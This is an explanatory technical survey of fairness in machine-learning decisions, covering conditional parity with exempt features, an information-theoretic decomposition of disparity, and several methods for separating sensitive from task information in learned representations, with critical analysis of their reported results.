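Judging every way sex can affect a hiring decision requires a complete causal diagram, which few employers have. A simpler approach starts by deciding which features the job requires, such as strength for a firefighter or coding skill for a software engineer. A decision may weigh these *critical features* even if they produce a difference between groups. The next step is to measure how much of the difference they account for.

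Other features can still be useful. If 60 percent of applicants pass a coding test and the employer can interview only 10 percent, it needs another feature, such as reference letters, to choose among those who passed. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) proposes that employers use such features to improve accuracy, but only to the extent that they add no disparity of their own.

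### Splitting the gap

The simplest rule is *conditional statistical parity*. People with the same critical features X_c must have the same chance of a positive decision, whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ X_c, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ X_c, A = b), or Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ X_c.

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary university. It has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants, and 800 of the women apply to medicine while 800 of the men apply to computer science. The choice of program plays the part of the critical feature. The table shows admission rates under fair and biased decisions:

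| | Medicine, women | Medicine, men | Computing, women | Computing, men | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Biased | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |

With fair decisions, the overall gap of 12 percentage points disappears within each program. With biased decisions the gap is 22 points, and women do 10 points worse than men in both programs. To split the 22 points, Žliobaitė and colleagues calculate

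explained gap = Σ_x P*(admit ∣ x) · [P(x ∣ men) − P(x ∣ women)],

where x is a program and P* is the rate at which it would have admitted people without bias. They estimate P* as the average of the male and female rates, which is 20 percent for medicine and 40 percent for computing. The explained gap is then 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, so 10 of the 22 points remain unexplained.

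The size of the explained part depends on the choice of P*. The biased university actually admitted 17 percent of all medical applicants and 43 percent of all computing applicants. Using those rates as P* would raise the explained part to 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. But medicine's rate is low partly because the university discriminated against women, who are most of the medical applicants. Treating that rate as fair would count some of this discrimination as a legitimate effect of program choice.

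Žliobaitė and colleagues remove only the unexplained part by correcting the training data within each program. One of their methods, *local massaging*, changes the labels of applicants near the threshold. In medicine, it relabels 40 rejected women as admitted and 10 admitted men as rejected. In computing, it relabels 10 rejected women as admitted and 40 admitted men as rejected. A model trained on the corrected data should then reproduce only the 12-point gap.

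Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, argue that removing the whole gap between groups would be reverse discrimination. In one set of American census data, women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and men 42.4. A model that predicted the same average salary for both would give men less than women for the same hours. This argument is persuasive if people choose their hours. If employers offer women fewer shifts, the difference in hours is itself partly unfair, but the method still treats its effect on salary as explained. The method assumes that all the bias in the records comes from decision-makers who directly gave one group worse outcomes.

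When several features are critical, an analyst can group similar people into clusters and compare men with women within each cluster, as Žliobaitė (2015) describes in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*.

### Where conditioning goes wrong

Dutta and colleagues test conditional parity on small invented cases. In one, an employer shows a job ad only to skilled men and unskilled women. If half of each sex is skilled, half the men and half the women see the ad, so seeing it is statistically independent of sex. Yet every skilled woman misses an ad that was relevant to her. Comparing men and women with the same skill exposes the bias, but if nobody has named skill as a critical feature, the test has nothing to condition on and the ad passes.

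Conditioning can also make a fair decision look unfair. Suppose a coding test gives one point for ability, and men get an extra point for reasons unrelated to ability. Men then score 1 or 2, and women score 0 or 1. An employer ignores the test and judges ability from code that applicants have published online, so sex has no influence on who gets hired. But among applicants who scored 1, all the women have the ability and none of the men do, so the employer hires every woman with that score and no man. This violates conditional parity if the test is the critical feature.

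The hardest case involves two features that are harmless separately but together reveal a sensitive attribute. Suppose a test has two versions, and each applicant gets one by a coin flip. Every man passes version 1 and fails version 2, and every woman does the opposite. Half of each sex passes, so neither the result nor the version alone helps predict an applicant's sex, but anyone who knows both can work it out with certainty.

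Suppose the test result is critical, and a model combines it with the version to hire only men. A path-specific analysis would allow this, because sex affects the decision only through the test result. Dutta and colleagues count it as unfair, because the model could not have made that decision from the result alone.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

These cases require a finer measure than mutual information, which earlier measured how much one variable tells about another. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two variables X₁ and X₂ give about an attribute A into four parts, none of them negative:

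I(A; (X₁, X₂)) = Uni(A : X₁ ∣ X₂) + Uni(A : X₂ ∣ X₁) + Red(A : (X₁, X₂)) + Syn(A : (X₁, X₂)).

*Unique* information is available from only one of the two variables, *redundant* information from either, and *synergistic* information only from both together.

Suppose A consists of three independent facts about a person: their sex, whether they are over 40, and whether they were born abroad. Each is as uncertain as a coin flip, so together they hold 3 bits. One file contains sex, age group and a scrambled version of birthplace. Another contains age group and the key that unscrambles birthplace. Sex is 1 bit of unique information in the first file, age group is 1 bit of redundant information, and birthplace is 1 bit of synergistic information. The second file has no unique information.

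Two further equations connect the parts to ordinary measures:

I(A; X₁) = Uni(A : X₁ ∣ X₂) + Red(A : (X₁, X₂))

I(A; X₁ ∣ X₂) = Uni(A : X₁ ∣ X₂) + Syn(A : (X₁, X₂)).

The second one explains why conditioning can mislead. Conditioning on X₂ removes the redundant information, as intended, but it also adds the synergistic information.

Since there are three equations and four unknown parts, one part needs its own definition. Dutta and colleagues use

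Uni(A : X₁ ∣ X₂) = min_Q I_Q(A; X₁ ∣ X₂),

where Q ranges over all distributions in which X₁ and X₂ each keep their own relationship with A. In other words, the analyst may change how the two variables combine, but not what either says about A by itself. The information that remains in the least favorable combination must come from X₁ alone.

For a hiring model, X₁ is the decision Ŷ and X₂ is the critical feature X_c. When the employer hires on ability and ignores the biased test, I(A; Ŷ ∣ X_c) is 0.5 bits, all of it synergistic. The unique information is zero, so it does not falsely indicate bias. In the job ad example, I(A; Ŷ ∣ X_c) is 1 bit if skill is critical, also all synergistic. The unique information is again zero, even though this decision is biased.

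### Exempt or not, visible or masked

To catch the job ad, Dutta and colleagues bring in the person's hidden traits U, which the attribute does not affect. They define the total disparity as

I(A; (Ŷ, U)).

This total is how much someone who knew the decision and all of the person's hidden traits could infer about the attribute. It is zero exactly when the decision is counterfactually fair, as Kusner and colleagues define it. The *visible* part is I(A; Ŷ), which anyone can calculate from decisions and group membership, and the rest is *masked*. In the job ad, the total is 1 bit, all of it masked by skill.

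Each part divides again into an *exempt* portion, which the critical features account for, and a *non-exempt* one. For the visible part, the exempt portion is the redundant information Red(A : (Ŷ, X_c)), and the non-exempt portion is the unique information Uni(A : Ŷ ∣ X_c). The whole non-exempt disparity, visible and masked, is

M = min Uni((A, U_a) : (Ŷ, U_b) ∣ X_c),

where the minimum is over every way to divide the hidden traits into U_a and U_b. Roughly, U_a holds traits that are already mixed with the attribute inside the critical feature, as ability is inside the biased coding score. U_b holds traits that enter the decision some other way. If the critical feature fully accounts for the disparity, some division makes M zero.

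Here are the results for the examples, in bits, with one more case in which the employer adds a fair measure of skill to a biased aptitude score:

| Basis of the decision | Critical feature | Visible, exempt | Masked, exempt | Visible, non-exempt | Masked, non-exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coding score | Coding score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill plus biased aptitude score | Skill | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
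| Job ad for skilled men and unskilled women | Skill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test result and version, used to find sex | Test result | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability alone | Coding score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, a score of 0 or 2 reveals the applicant's sex, and half of all applicants have one of those scores. The other half score 1, which doesn't reveal their sex because either an able woman or a less able man could have that score.

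### Six conditions that no formula on recorded data can meet

Dutta and colleagues arrived at M by asking what any measure of non-exempt disparity should do. They require that:

1. It is zero if the attribute has no causal influence on the decision.
2. It is above zero if the decision contains unique information about the attribute that the critical features lack.
3. It is above zero in cases like the job ad, where a non-critical feature brings in the attribute behind a mask. It is zero if, for some division of the hidden traits, (A, U_a) and (Ŷ, U_b) are independent given the critical features.
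4. It equals the total disparity if no feature is critical.
5. It never rises when another feature becomes critical.
6. It is zero if every feature is critical.

M meets all six, but calculating it requires the causal model because nobody records the hidden traits. Dutta and colleagues prove that no *observational* measure, meaning one calculated from the recorded data alone, can meet all six.

Their proof compares two situations that produce the same data. Suppose a model receives each person's sex and the result of a skill test, which is critical. It selects men with high results and women with low ones. The four kinds of people are equally common:

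| Sex | Test result | Selected? | Skill if the test is accurate | Skill if the test reverses women's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | High | Yes | High | High |
| Man | Low | No | Low | Low |
| Woman | High | No | High | Low |
| Woman | Low | Yes | Low | High |

If the test is accurate, the model selects skilled men and unskilled women, as the job ad did, and condition 3 requires a measure above zero. If the test reverses women's results, the model corrects for this and selects skilled people of both sexes. Sex then has no influence, and condition 1 requires a measure of zero. The records of sex, test results and decisions are identical in both situations, so any formula applied to them gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in at least one.

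A test is unlikely to exactly reverse one group's results, and the proof shows only that some datasets are ambiguous. An employer can also resolve the ambiguity by gathering new evidence, for instance by watching a few of the rejected women work. Dutta and colleagues say that I(A; Ŷ ∣ X_c) is a reasonable substitute for M if the attribute's influences do not cancel in this way.

Even with the full causal model, using M requires some judgment. The six conditions do not determine its scale, so 0.4 bits of disparity is not necessarily twice as bad as 0.2. People also have to decide which masks matter. If a coin flip replaces skill in the job ad example, the same formula describes a lottery in which everyone has an even chance of seeing the ad, which seems harmless. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (2020),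 exempted masks from non-critical features, treating them like coin flips, but the later measure counts them.

### Training with a penalty

A developer can try to remove the non-exempt part during training by minimizing

prediction error + λ · penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier paper compares a penalty on all dependence, I(A; Ŷ), with one on the dependence that remains given the critical feature, I(A; Ŷ ∣ X_c). Both are approximations based on correlations. For the conditional penalty, the program sorts people into bins by their critical feature and averages the dependence within the bins.

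In the simulation, a model decides who sees an ad for an editing job that requires good English. It uses three scores, for writing samples, browsing history and living nearby. Native speakers score higher on average for writing and browsing, but only the writing score is critical. The model learns from past decisions in which all three scores had equal weight.

| Penalty | Weight on writing | Weight on browsing | Weight on living nearby | Accuracy |
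|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 98.5% |
| All dependence, λ = 4 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 3.76 | 81.1% |
| All dependence, λ = 10 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 13.9 | 70.2% |
| Conditional, λ = 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.91 | 89.6% |
| Conditional, λ = 10 | 2.05 | 0.02 | 2.57 | 80.8% |

The penalty on all dependence hardly changed the weight on writing but greatly increased the weight on living nearby, so writing's share of the total weight fell from a third to about 6 percent at λ = 10. The model mostly chose people by where they lived, which has nothing to do with being a native speaker and little to do with editing. The conditional penalty almost eliminated the weight on browsing and raised writing's share to 44 percent.

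The accuracy figures measure agreement with past decisions that relied on browsing, so a fairer model should agree with them less. The same λ also does not guarantee the same reduction in unfairness under both penalties. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* addresses this by calculating M directly in four simulations, where the researchers know the causal model. They trained neural networks with five penalties: all dependence, dependence given the past decisions (for equalized odds), unique information, conditional dependence, and conditional dependence that also holds fixed a non-critical feature they suspected of being a mask.

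In a simulation much like the editing job, the last three gave a better trade-off between accuracy and M than the first two. The equalized odds penalty had little effect, because it treats biased past decisions as correct.

Two other simulations modeled political bias in showing ads for newspaper jobs. Past decisions had shown the ads to good writers with the preferred politics, and also to poor writers with the opposite politics so that the overall numbers looked neutral. When writing was a critical feature, both conditional penalties reduced the masked disparity, and the other three did not. When no feature was critical, only the penalty that held the suspected masking feature fixed reduced the disparity, and the researchers had to know which feature to suspect.

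In the remaining simulation, past decisions depended only on ability and interest in current events, and the model had almost no non-exempt disparity to begin with. The conditional penalties indicated a disparity anyway, and trying to remove it greatly reduced accuracy and slightly increased M. The unique-information penalty did not make this error, so it is the more cautious choice, though it misses masked bias.

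Dutta and colleagues also used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, with weekly working hours as the critical feature. After they penalized all dependence on sex, the predictions contained more information about sex among people who worked the same hours than overall. Penalizing unique information mainly reduced that information and left much of the other dependence on sex in place. The penalties therefore change the quantities they target, but because the true causal model is unknown, the results do not show that the models became fairer.

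### Who decides what is critical?

Dutta and colleagues take the list of critical features as given, and say that researchers should draw it up with lawyers and social scientists. Žliobaitė and colleagues also leave the choice to the law or to experts. They suggest that working hours may justify a difference in pay, but that being recorded as a husband or a wife does not, because that is almost the same as recording sex. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) describes a proposal by legal scholars that European courts make the choice case by case.

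Employers have a reason to want a long list of features, because under conditions 5 and 6 each feature they add can only lower the measured disparity, and adding every feature lowers it to zero. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that conditional parity lets decision-makers game the system. Auditors should therefore decide which features belong on the list before anyone measures the gap, and ask for evidence that each one matters to the job. Otherwise a company like Duke Power could add its aptitude tests to the list.

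Evidence that a test is relevant to the job is still not enough, because a relevant test can be biased. The coding test in the earlier example measures ability, so it could easily qualify as critical. If it does, an employer who ranks applicants by the biased score has a non-exempt disparity of zero and satisfies conditional parity, while the employer who hires on ability instead of the score violates conditional parity. The second employer rightly passes under M, but so does the first, because M exempts any bias in the critical feature.

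An employer can look for such a fault by comparing how men and women with the same score later perform. If the test understates women's ability, the women should do better than the men, as they would among the applicants who scored 1. But the employer can compare only the people it hired, and if supervisors rate women lower for the same work, their ratings can hide the fault in the test.

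## How can a model learn to keep useful and sensitive information apart?

An employer can name a coding test as a critical feature, but nobody can mark each pixel of a chest X-ray as legitimate or not. For images, text and large tables, researchers instead change the representation, the list of numbers from which a model predicts. Early methods tried to remove information about the sensitive attribute from the representation. Later methods collect that information in a separate part, which a designer can then drop, weaken or keep.

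### Describing people by prototypes

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagined an impartial body that would convert everyone's data into a representation that hides each person's group. A company could then train any model it liked on the converted data.

Their method compares each person with a small set of *prototypes*, which are invented people whose features change during training. A person's share for prototype k is

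M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where v_k is the prototype's list of features and d is the distance between it and the person. The shares add up to 1, and closer prototypes get larger ones. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

- The parity term compares the two groups' average shares for each prototype and adds up the differences.
- The reconstruction term measures how badly a mixture of the prototypes, in the person's shares, reproduces the person's features. Without it, training could hide the group by throwing almost everything away.
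- The prediction term measures errors in predicting the outcome, which the model calculates as a weighted sum of the shares.

Because the score is a weighted sum of the shares, equal average shares give both groups the same average score. On census data about income, the chance of belonging to any one prototype differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues also used the representation to predict age, a task it was not built for. Accuracy was less than 7 percent lower than with a model trained on the original data, and the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions was more than 97 percent smaller. The software library Fairlearn now includes a prototype method with the same three kinds of loss.

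But groups with equal average shares can still differ greatly. Suppose there are two prototypes. Everyone in group a has a 50 percent share for each, while half of group b has 100 percent for the first and the other half has 100 percent for the second. The parity term is zero, yet a person's shares reveal their group. If the score is the share for the first prototype and the threshold is 60 percent, the model selects half of group b and nobody from group a.

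### The variational fair autoencoder

Later methods compare the whole distribution of representations between groups. Many use an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses an input into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. In a *variational* autoencoder, the encoder produces a range of plausible codes for each input. Training penalizes the encoder when this range departs from a standard bell-shaped distribution, which limits how much information the code can hold.

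Gitiaux and Rangwala (2021), in *Fair Representations by Compression*, describe a fair version that Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2015. Its decoder receives the sensitive attribute directly, so the code does not need to repeat it. With X for the input, Z for the code and A for the attribute, Gitiaux and Rangwala show that

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(X; (Z, A)) + I(X; A).

The last term depends only on the data, and the middle term stays the same if the decoder can still rebuild the input equally well. In that case, every bit that compression removes from the code is a bit about the attribute. Suppose a record contains only a person's sex and whether they are skilled, and that these are independent and each equally likely to take either of two values. A code that holds both facts has 2 bits. If the decoder is given the person's sex separately, a code that holds only skill is enough to rebuild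 the record, and the formula gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 bits about sex.

But when skill and sex are correlated, a code that captures skill still reveals something about sex. The fair autoencoder therefore adds a penalty called *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the average similarity of codes within each group with the average similarity of codes across groups. With a suitable measure of similarity, the penalty is zero only when the codes have the same distribution in both groups, so it would detect the difference in the prototype example.

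### Training against an adversary

Another way to find leftover information is to train a second model, the *adversary*, to predict the attribute from the representation. Training repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns each person's features into a representation.
2. A predictor estimates the outcome from the representation, and the adversary estimates the person's group from it.
3. The predictor and the adversary each change to reduce their own errors.
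4. The encoder changes to reduce the predictor's errors and increase the adversary's.

The encoder therefore minimizes

prediction error − λ · adversary's error,

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to hide the attribute. Most programs do this with *gradient reversal*. They calculate how the encoder would have to change to help the adversary, multiply that change by −1, and apply the result.

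The adversary's inputs determine which kind of fairness the method aims for. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues match different adversarial objectives to demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. An adversary that receives only the representation leads to demographic parity, and one that also receives the true outcome leads to equalized odds.

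Adversarial methods remain common. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient reversal in a model that learns from many artificial tables and can then make predictions from a new one without retraining. A bank using the model would only have to mark the sensitive column. On 120 tasks from American census surveys, the model improved measures of group fairness by 32 to 75 percent over the strongest ordinary model of this type, while accuracy fell by 2 to 11 percent. According to the paper, gradient reversal also makes the model rely less on proxies for the sensitive attribute.

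*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) combines an adversary with a mask for chest X-rays. The model divides each image into patches, uses the mask to select those that best match the disease label, and uses the adversary to suppress information about race or gender in them. On one dataset, its accuracy was 80.5 percent, versus 78.0 for an ordinary network. The ratio of the lowest true positive rate among racial groups to the highest rose from 68 to 87 percent. Part of that improvement may come from the type of network, because an ordinary vision transformer already reached 77 percent. For groups defined by both race and gender, the ratio rose only from 68.5 to 70.5 percent.

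### What removal deletes

All these methods remove useful information if it is correlated with the attribute. In the earlier example of a disease caused by exposure at work, a representation can hide a person's group only by misrecording some people's exposure. Since 20 percent of group a and 70 percent of group b are exposed, it could record 45 percent of each as exposed, which would wrongly count a quarter of group a as exposed and a quarter of group b as unexposed.

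The true risk is 42 percent for exposed people and 2 percent for everyone else. With the altered records, the risk is 31 percent among people recorded as exposed and 11 percent among the rest. Any other share between 20 and 70 percent would still misrecord a quarter of the population. The independence requirement causes this loss, so a better encoder could not avoid it.

Researchers have known about this problem from the start. Zemel and colleagues note that the outcome may really be correlated with group membership, and call for a framework that forces neither equality nor quotas. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* notes that full independence can greatly reduce accuracy, and recommends representations that trade some fairness for usefulness.

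### Reserving part of the code for each attribute

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, proposed a code whose users can decide later what to hide. Their variational autoencoder divides it into a general part, z, and one reserved number for each sensitive attribute, such as b₁ for sex and b₂ for age. Training combines four terms:

- A reconstruction term rewards the decoder for rebuilding the input from the whole code.
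- A predictiveness term rewards each reserved number for predicting its own attribute. Its weight is α.
- A disentanglement term penalizes dependence between the reserved numbers, and between them and z. Its weight is γ.
- A regularizing term keeps the code close to a standard distribution, as in any variational autoencoder.

The method measures dependence by shuffling the parts of the code between people, so that one person's b₁ is paired with another person's z. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the shuffled codes from the real ones. If even a strong classifier does no better than chance, the parts are independent.

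A hospital could hide sex by deleting b₁ or replacing it with random noise. Deleting both b₁ and b₂ would also hide combinations of sex and age, such as being an older woman. The hospital would need to know people's attributes to train the encoder but not to use it, and it could choose the prediction task after training. For most of the subgroups tested, the method balanced accuracy and fairness at least as well as earlier disentangling methods on data about crime in American communities and on photographs of celebrities.

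The separation still has a drawback, because z has to be independent of b₁. In the promotion example, men's average rating is 10 and women's is 6, and the company considers 3 points of that gap unfair and 1 point fair. Suppose half its employees are women. A perfectly disentangled code would put sex in b₁ and each person's distance from the average for their sex in z. If the company deletes b₁, both averages become 8, which removes the fair point along with the unfair 3. If it keeps b₁, the full 4-point gap remains.

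### Why separation needs labels

Creager and colleagues use recorded attributes to determine what each reserved number means. Many researchers had tried to find the separate factors in unlabeled data, which would be more convenient. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues compared these attempts in extensive experiments and concluded that separating the factors, known as disentanglement, requires built-in assumptions about the data and possibly some labels. They suggested fairness as a suitable use because the sensitive attributes can supply the labels.

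A small example shows the difficulty. Let s be a sensitive trait and t a useful one, and suppose both follow the same bell curve and are unrelated. Now define

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2.

The mixtures u and v follow the same bell curve as s and t, and they are also independent of each other. A decoder can rebuild the data equally well from either pair. An algorithm that looks only for independent factors could therefore return u and v instead of s and t, the pair that separates the sensitive trait. Deleting u or v would then leave half of the variance in s behind.

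Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe *FairDRL-ST*, their system for predicting demand for shared bicycles and other transport, as unsupervised because it does not need demographic group labels. But its adversarial part compares generated values of the sensitive attribute with true ones, so the system still receives information about what to separate. It is therefore not a counterexample to Locatello and colleagues' conclusion.

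### Masking a channel in graph data

Some datasets record connections between people, such as friendships on a social network. A *graph neural network* builds each person's representation partly from their neighbors' data. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement*, found that existing ways of making such networks fairer also made them less accurate. They blame the removal of task information that is correlated with the attribute. Their alternative, FairSAD, works as follows:

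1. For each connection, a small network estimates how likely each of four hidden factors is to explain it. Two people might be friends because they live in the same region, for example, or because they share a hobby.
2. Each factor has its own channel, which is a block of the representation. The channel combines data from a person's neighbors and gives more weight to connections that its factor explains.
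3. One penalty discourages statistical dependence between channels. Another makes the channels distinct enough for a classifier to tell them apart.
4. A mask multiplies each number in the representation by a weight. Training penalizes any covariance with the sensitive attribute that remains after masking, so numbers that reveal the attribute get small weights.

The full loss adds these penalties to the ordinary prediction error. On all five datasets, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions was smaller than with an ordinary graph network, while AUC was higher on three datasets and hardly changed on two. On a dataset of bail decisions, for example, the difference fell from 9.2 to 3.0 points and AUC rose from 87.1 to 88.5.

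The most striking drop was on German credit data, where the difference in approval rates fell from 36.3 points to 0.25. However, FairSAD seems to have approved almost everyone, which would make the rates nearly equal for any model. F1 combines the share of approved applicants who are good risks with the share of good risks who are approved. About 70 percent of the applicants in these data are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would have an F1 score of 82.4, and FairSAD scored 82.3.

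The mask seems to matter more than the separation on some data. On a second credit dataset, removing the separation left the difference between groups at about 2.4 points but lowered AUC by 1.6, while removing the mask raised the difference to 6.5 points. On one of two social network datasets, the separation mattered more.

Zhu, Li and colleagues prove that if FairSAD's channels are fully independent, at most one of them can be related to the sensitive attribute. Exposure at work is related to the group, so it would have to share that channel with the attribute, and the mask would weaken both. Their claim that FairSAD preserves task information related to the attribute is therefore hard to accept in general.

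### Directions for the task, the attribute or both

In *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) treat the shared information as a separate category. They describe a representation as a space with many directions, each a weighted combination of the representation's numbers. Some directions help predict only the outcome, some only the attribute, and some both. In the disease example, the medical test result helps predict only the disease, a patient's first language might reveal only the group, and exposure helps predict both.

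Their method, Sequential Fair Projection, has four steps:

1. Estimate the directions that predict the outcome and the directions that predict the attribute.
2. Find the s directions that they share, and rank them by how strongly they predict both.
3. Remove every direction that predicts the attribute, and find what remains useful for the task.
4. Add back the first m shared directions and train an ordinary model on the result.

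With m = 0, the model uses only task information that does not overlap with the attribute. With m = s, it uses everything relevant to the outcome. Shi and colleagues prove that the best possible prediction error never rises as m increases. In their simulations, each added direction lowered overall error but increased the difference between the groups' errors.

They also conclude that the predictions are independent of the attribute when m = 0. Removing directions at right angles to those that remain is not enough to guarantee this. For example, income and years of education can lie on separate axes and still be correlated, so removing one can leave information about it in the other.

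On census data about income, the method reduced the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 17.4 to 3.8 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9 to 76.9 percent, not far above that of a model that gives everyone the same answer. On data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, with age as the sensitive attribute, the difference fell from 6.7 to 0.5 points and accuracy fell only from 91.2 to 89.7 percent. But about 88 percent of those clients declined the offer, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been almost as accurate. The other methods in the comparison were only 59 to 73 percent accurate on the bank data.

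### Adding noise to the sensitive part

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adds two small trainable modules to a large pretrained image model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The task module learns to predict, for example, whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and the sensitive module learns to predict the person's gender. Each module outputs a vector. The method limits the length of the sensitive vector, adds random noise to it, and joins it to the task vector. The final classifier takes the combined vector as input.

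The loss has these parts:

- Two prediction terms train the modules on their own labels.
- A separation term discourages the two lists from pointing in similar directions. It also penalizes dependence between the task list and the attribute, using a measure called HSIC. This measure rises when pairs of people with similar lists tend to belong to the same group.
- A fairness term penalizes the difference between the groups' average predictions.

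For smiling, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 93.1 percent and the difference in positive predictions between men and women fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points. For wavy hair, accuracy rose from 84.4 to 87.8 percent and the difference fell from 37.8 to 30.4 points, which is still large.

Much of the reduction came from the fairness term. With only that term and a task module, the difference for smiling fell to 11.1 points, with 91.4 percent accuracy. In another task, predicting whether a person has a big nose with age as the attribute, the full method left a slightly larger difference than the fairness term alone (22.9 points compared with 22.2), but its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

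Tang and colleagues also trained attackers to predict gender from each list. The attackers were right 99.0 percent of the time with the clean sensitive list, 68.3 percent with the task list and 52.1 percent with the combined list. The last figure is misleadingly low because of a weakness in the attacker. The combined list contains the task list, so an attacker that ignored the noisy half would be right 68.3 percent of the time.

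The noise also offers little protection against someone who can submit the same photograph repeatedly. The method draws new noise each time, and averaging k draws divides the noise variance by k. With 50 draws, the attacker predicted gender correctly 92.5 percent of the time.

### Learning which dimensions to exclude

FairNVT fixes in advance how many of the representation's numbers, or dimensions, go to each part. In *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026), the model instead learns this during training. It assigns every dimension to either a Fair Space or a Sensitive Space, and the classifier uses only the Fair Space.

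For dimension j, let V_y be how much its values vary among people with the same outcome, and V_a how much they vary among people in the same group. The method calculates

w_j = V_a / (V_y + V_a)

and puts the dimension in the Fair Space if w_j is above 0.5. A dimension that is nearly constant among ill people and nearly constant among healthy people has a small V_y, so it goes to the Fair Space. One that is nearly constant within each group goes to the Sensitive Space. Training alternates between updating the network and updating this assignment, and the network's loss has three parts:

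- A task term measures the classifier's errors when it uses only the Fair Space.
- A compression term pulls people with the same outcome together in the Fair Space and people in the same group together in the Sensitive Space.
- A dependence term uses HSIC to penalize information about the attribute in the Fair Space and reward it in the Sensitive Space.

Shkabrii and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs that people had labeled as attractive or not, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They measured accuracy by *average precision*, which is higher when a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

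An ordinary model had an average precision of 84.5, and its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 52.8 points. Penalizing dependence across the whole representation reduced the difference to 26.6. Adding the mask reduced it to 22.2, and adding the terms that draw sensitive information into its own space reduced it to 18.3. Average precision was 80 to 81 in all three cases. Giving the sensitive information its own space therefore helped, but most of the reduction came from the penalty on dependence, which is a removal method.

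A sufficiently flexible model can still recover gender from the Fair Space. The method tolerated missing labels better than wrong ones. The difference was 28.0 points with 30 percent of the gender labels missing, but the improvement disappeared when 30 percent were wrong.

Under the formula for w_j, a small change in the data can decide which space receives information that serves both purposes. Suppose that one dimension records exposure at work exactly, as 1 or 0, and the two groups are the same size. Then V_y is 0.186 and V_a is 0.185, so w_j is just below 0.5 and the main cause of the disease goes to the Sensitive Space. If 65 percent of group b were exposed instead of 70 percent, w_j would be about 0.52 and exposure would go to the Fair Space, although it is equally relevant to the diagnosis in both cases. In practice the encoder also changes during training, but the rule compares only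 the strength of two correlations.

### What the separating methods have in common

| Method | What it separates | What the final classifier sees | Labels needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creager and colleagues' autoencoder | One reserved number per attribute from the rest of the code | The code without the reserved numbers the user deletes | Attributes; the task can come later |
| FairSAD | Channels for hidden factors in a network of people | All channels, after a mask weakens those related to the attribute | Task and attribute |
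| Sequential Fair Projection | Directions for the task, the attribute or both | Task-only directions and a chosen number of shared ones | Task and attribute |
| FairNVT | A task list and a sensitive list | The task list and a noisy sensitive list | Task and attribute |
| FairSplit | Dimensions of one representation | Only the Fair Space | Task and attribute |

Separation preserves task information that removal would destroy, as papers in this field often say, but only if the model can separate that information from the sensitive attribute. A crude removal method might damage the medical test result while it hides the group, and a good separation method would leave the result intact. But FairSplit discards the sensitive part, and FairSAD and FairNVT weaken it, so any task information that can't be separated from the attribute is lost or weakened too.

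Shkabrii and colleagues provide direct evidence of this. In one experiment, they changed only how much the outcome's base rate differed between the groups. FairSplit reduced average precision by 0.9 when the difference was 5 points and by 6.7 when it was 45 points.

None of the five methods determines whether shared information is legitimate to use. A doctor should consider exposure at work, while a court has good reason to ignore a neighborhood's level of policing, yet both factors can have the same statistical relationship to a group and to a recorded outcome.

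### Keeping a chosen share

Sequential Fair Projection comes closest to letting a designer keep part of the shared information, because the designer chooses m. But it adds the shared directions in order of predictive strength. If a lender's data contain one shared direction for income and a stronger one for neighborhood, the method adds neighborhood first. A lender that wants to use income but not neighborhood would have to inspect the directions and choose between them itself, which is difficult when a direction mixes dozens of features.

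Researchers often choose by an accuracy target instead. Shi and colleagues suggest considering only the values of m that keep at least 95 percent of the original accuracy, then choosing the one with the smallest difference between groups. Shkabrii and colleagues use a similar rule to compare methods. *Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (2021) scores models by their accuracy minus the average difference between groups, so a one-point gain in accuracy offsets a one-point increase in that difference. These rules are easy to apply, but they limit how much accuracy a model may lose without accounting for which information the model discards.

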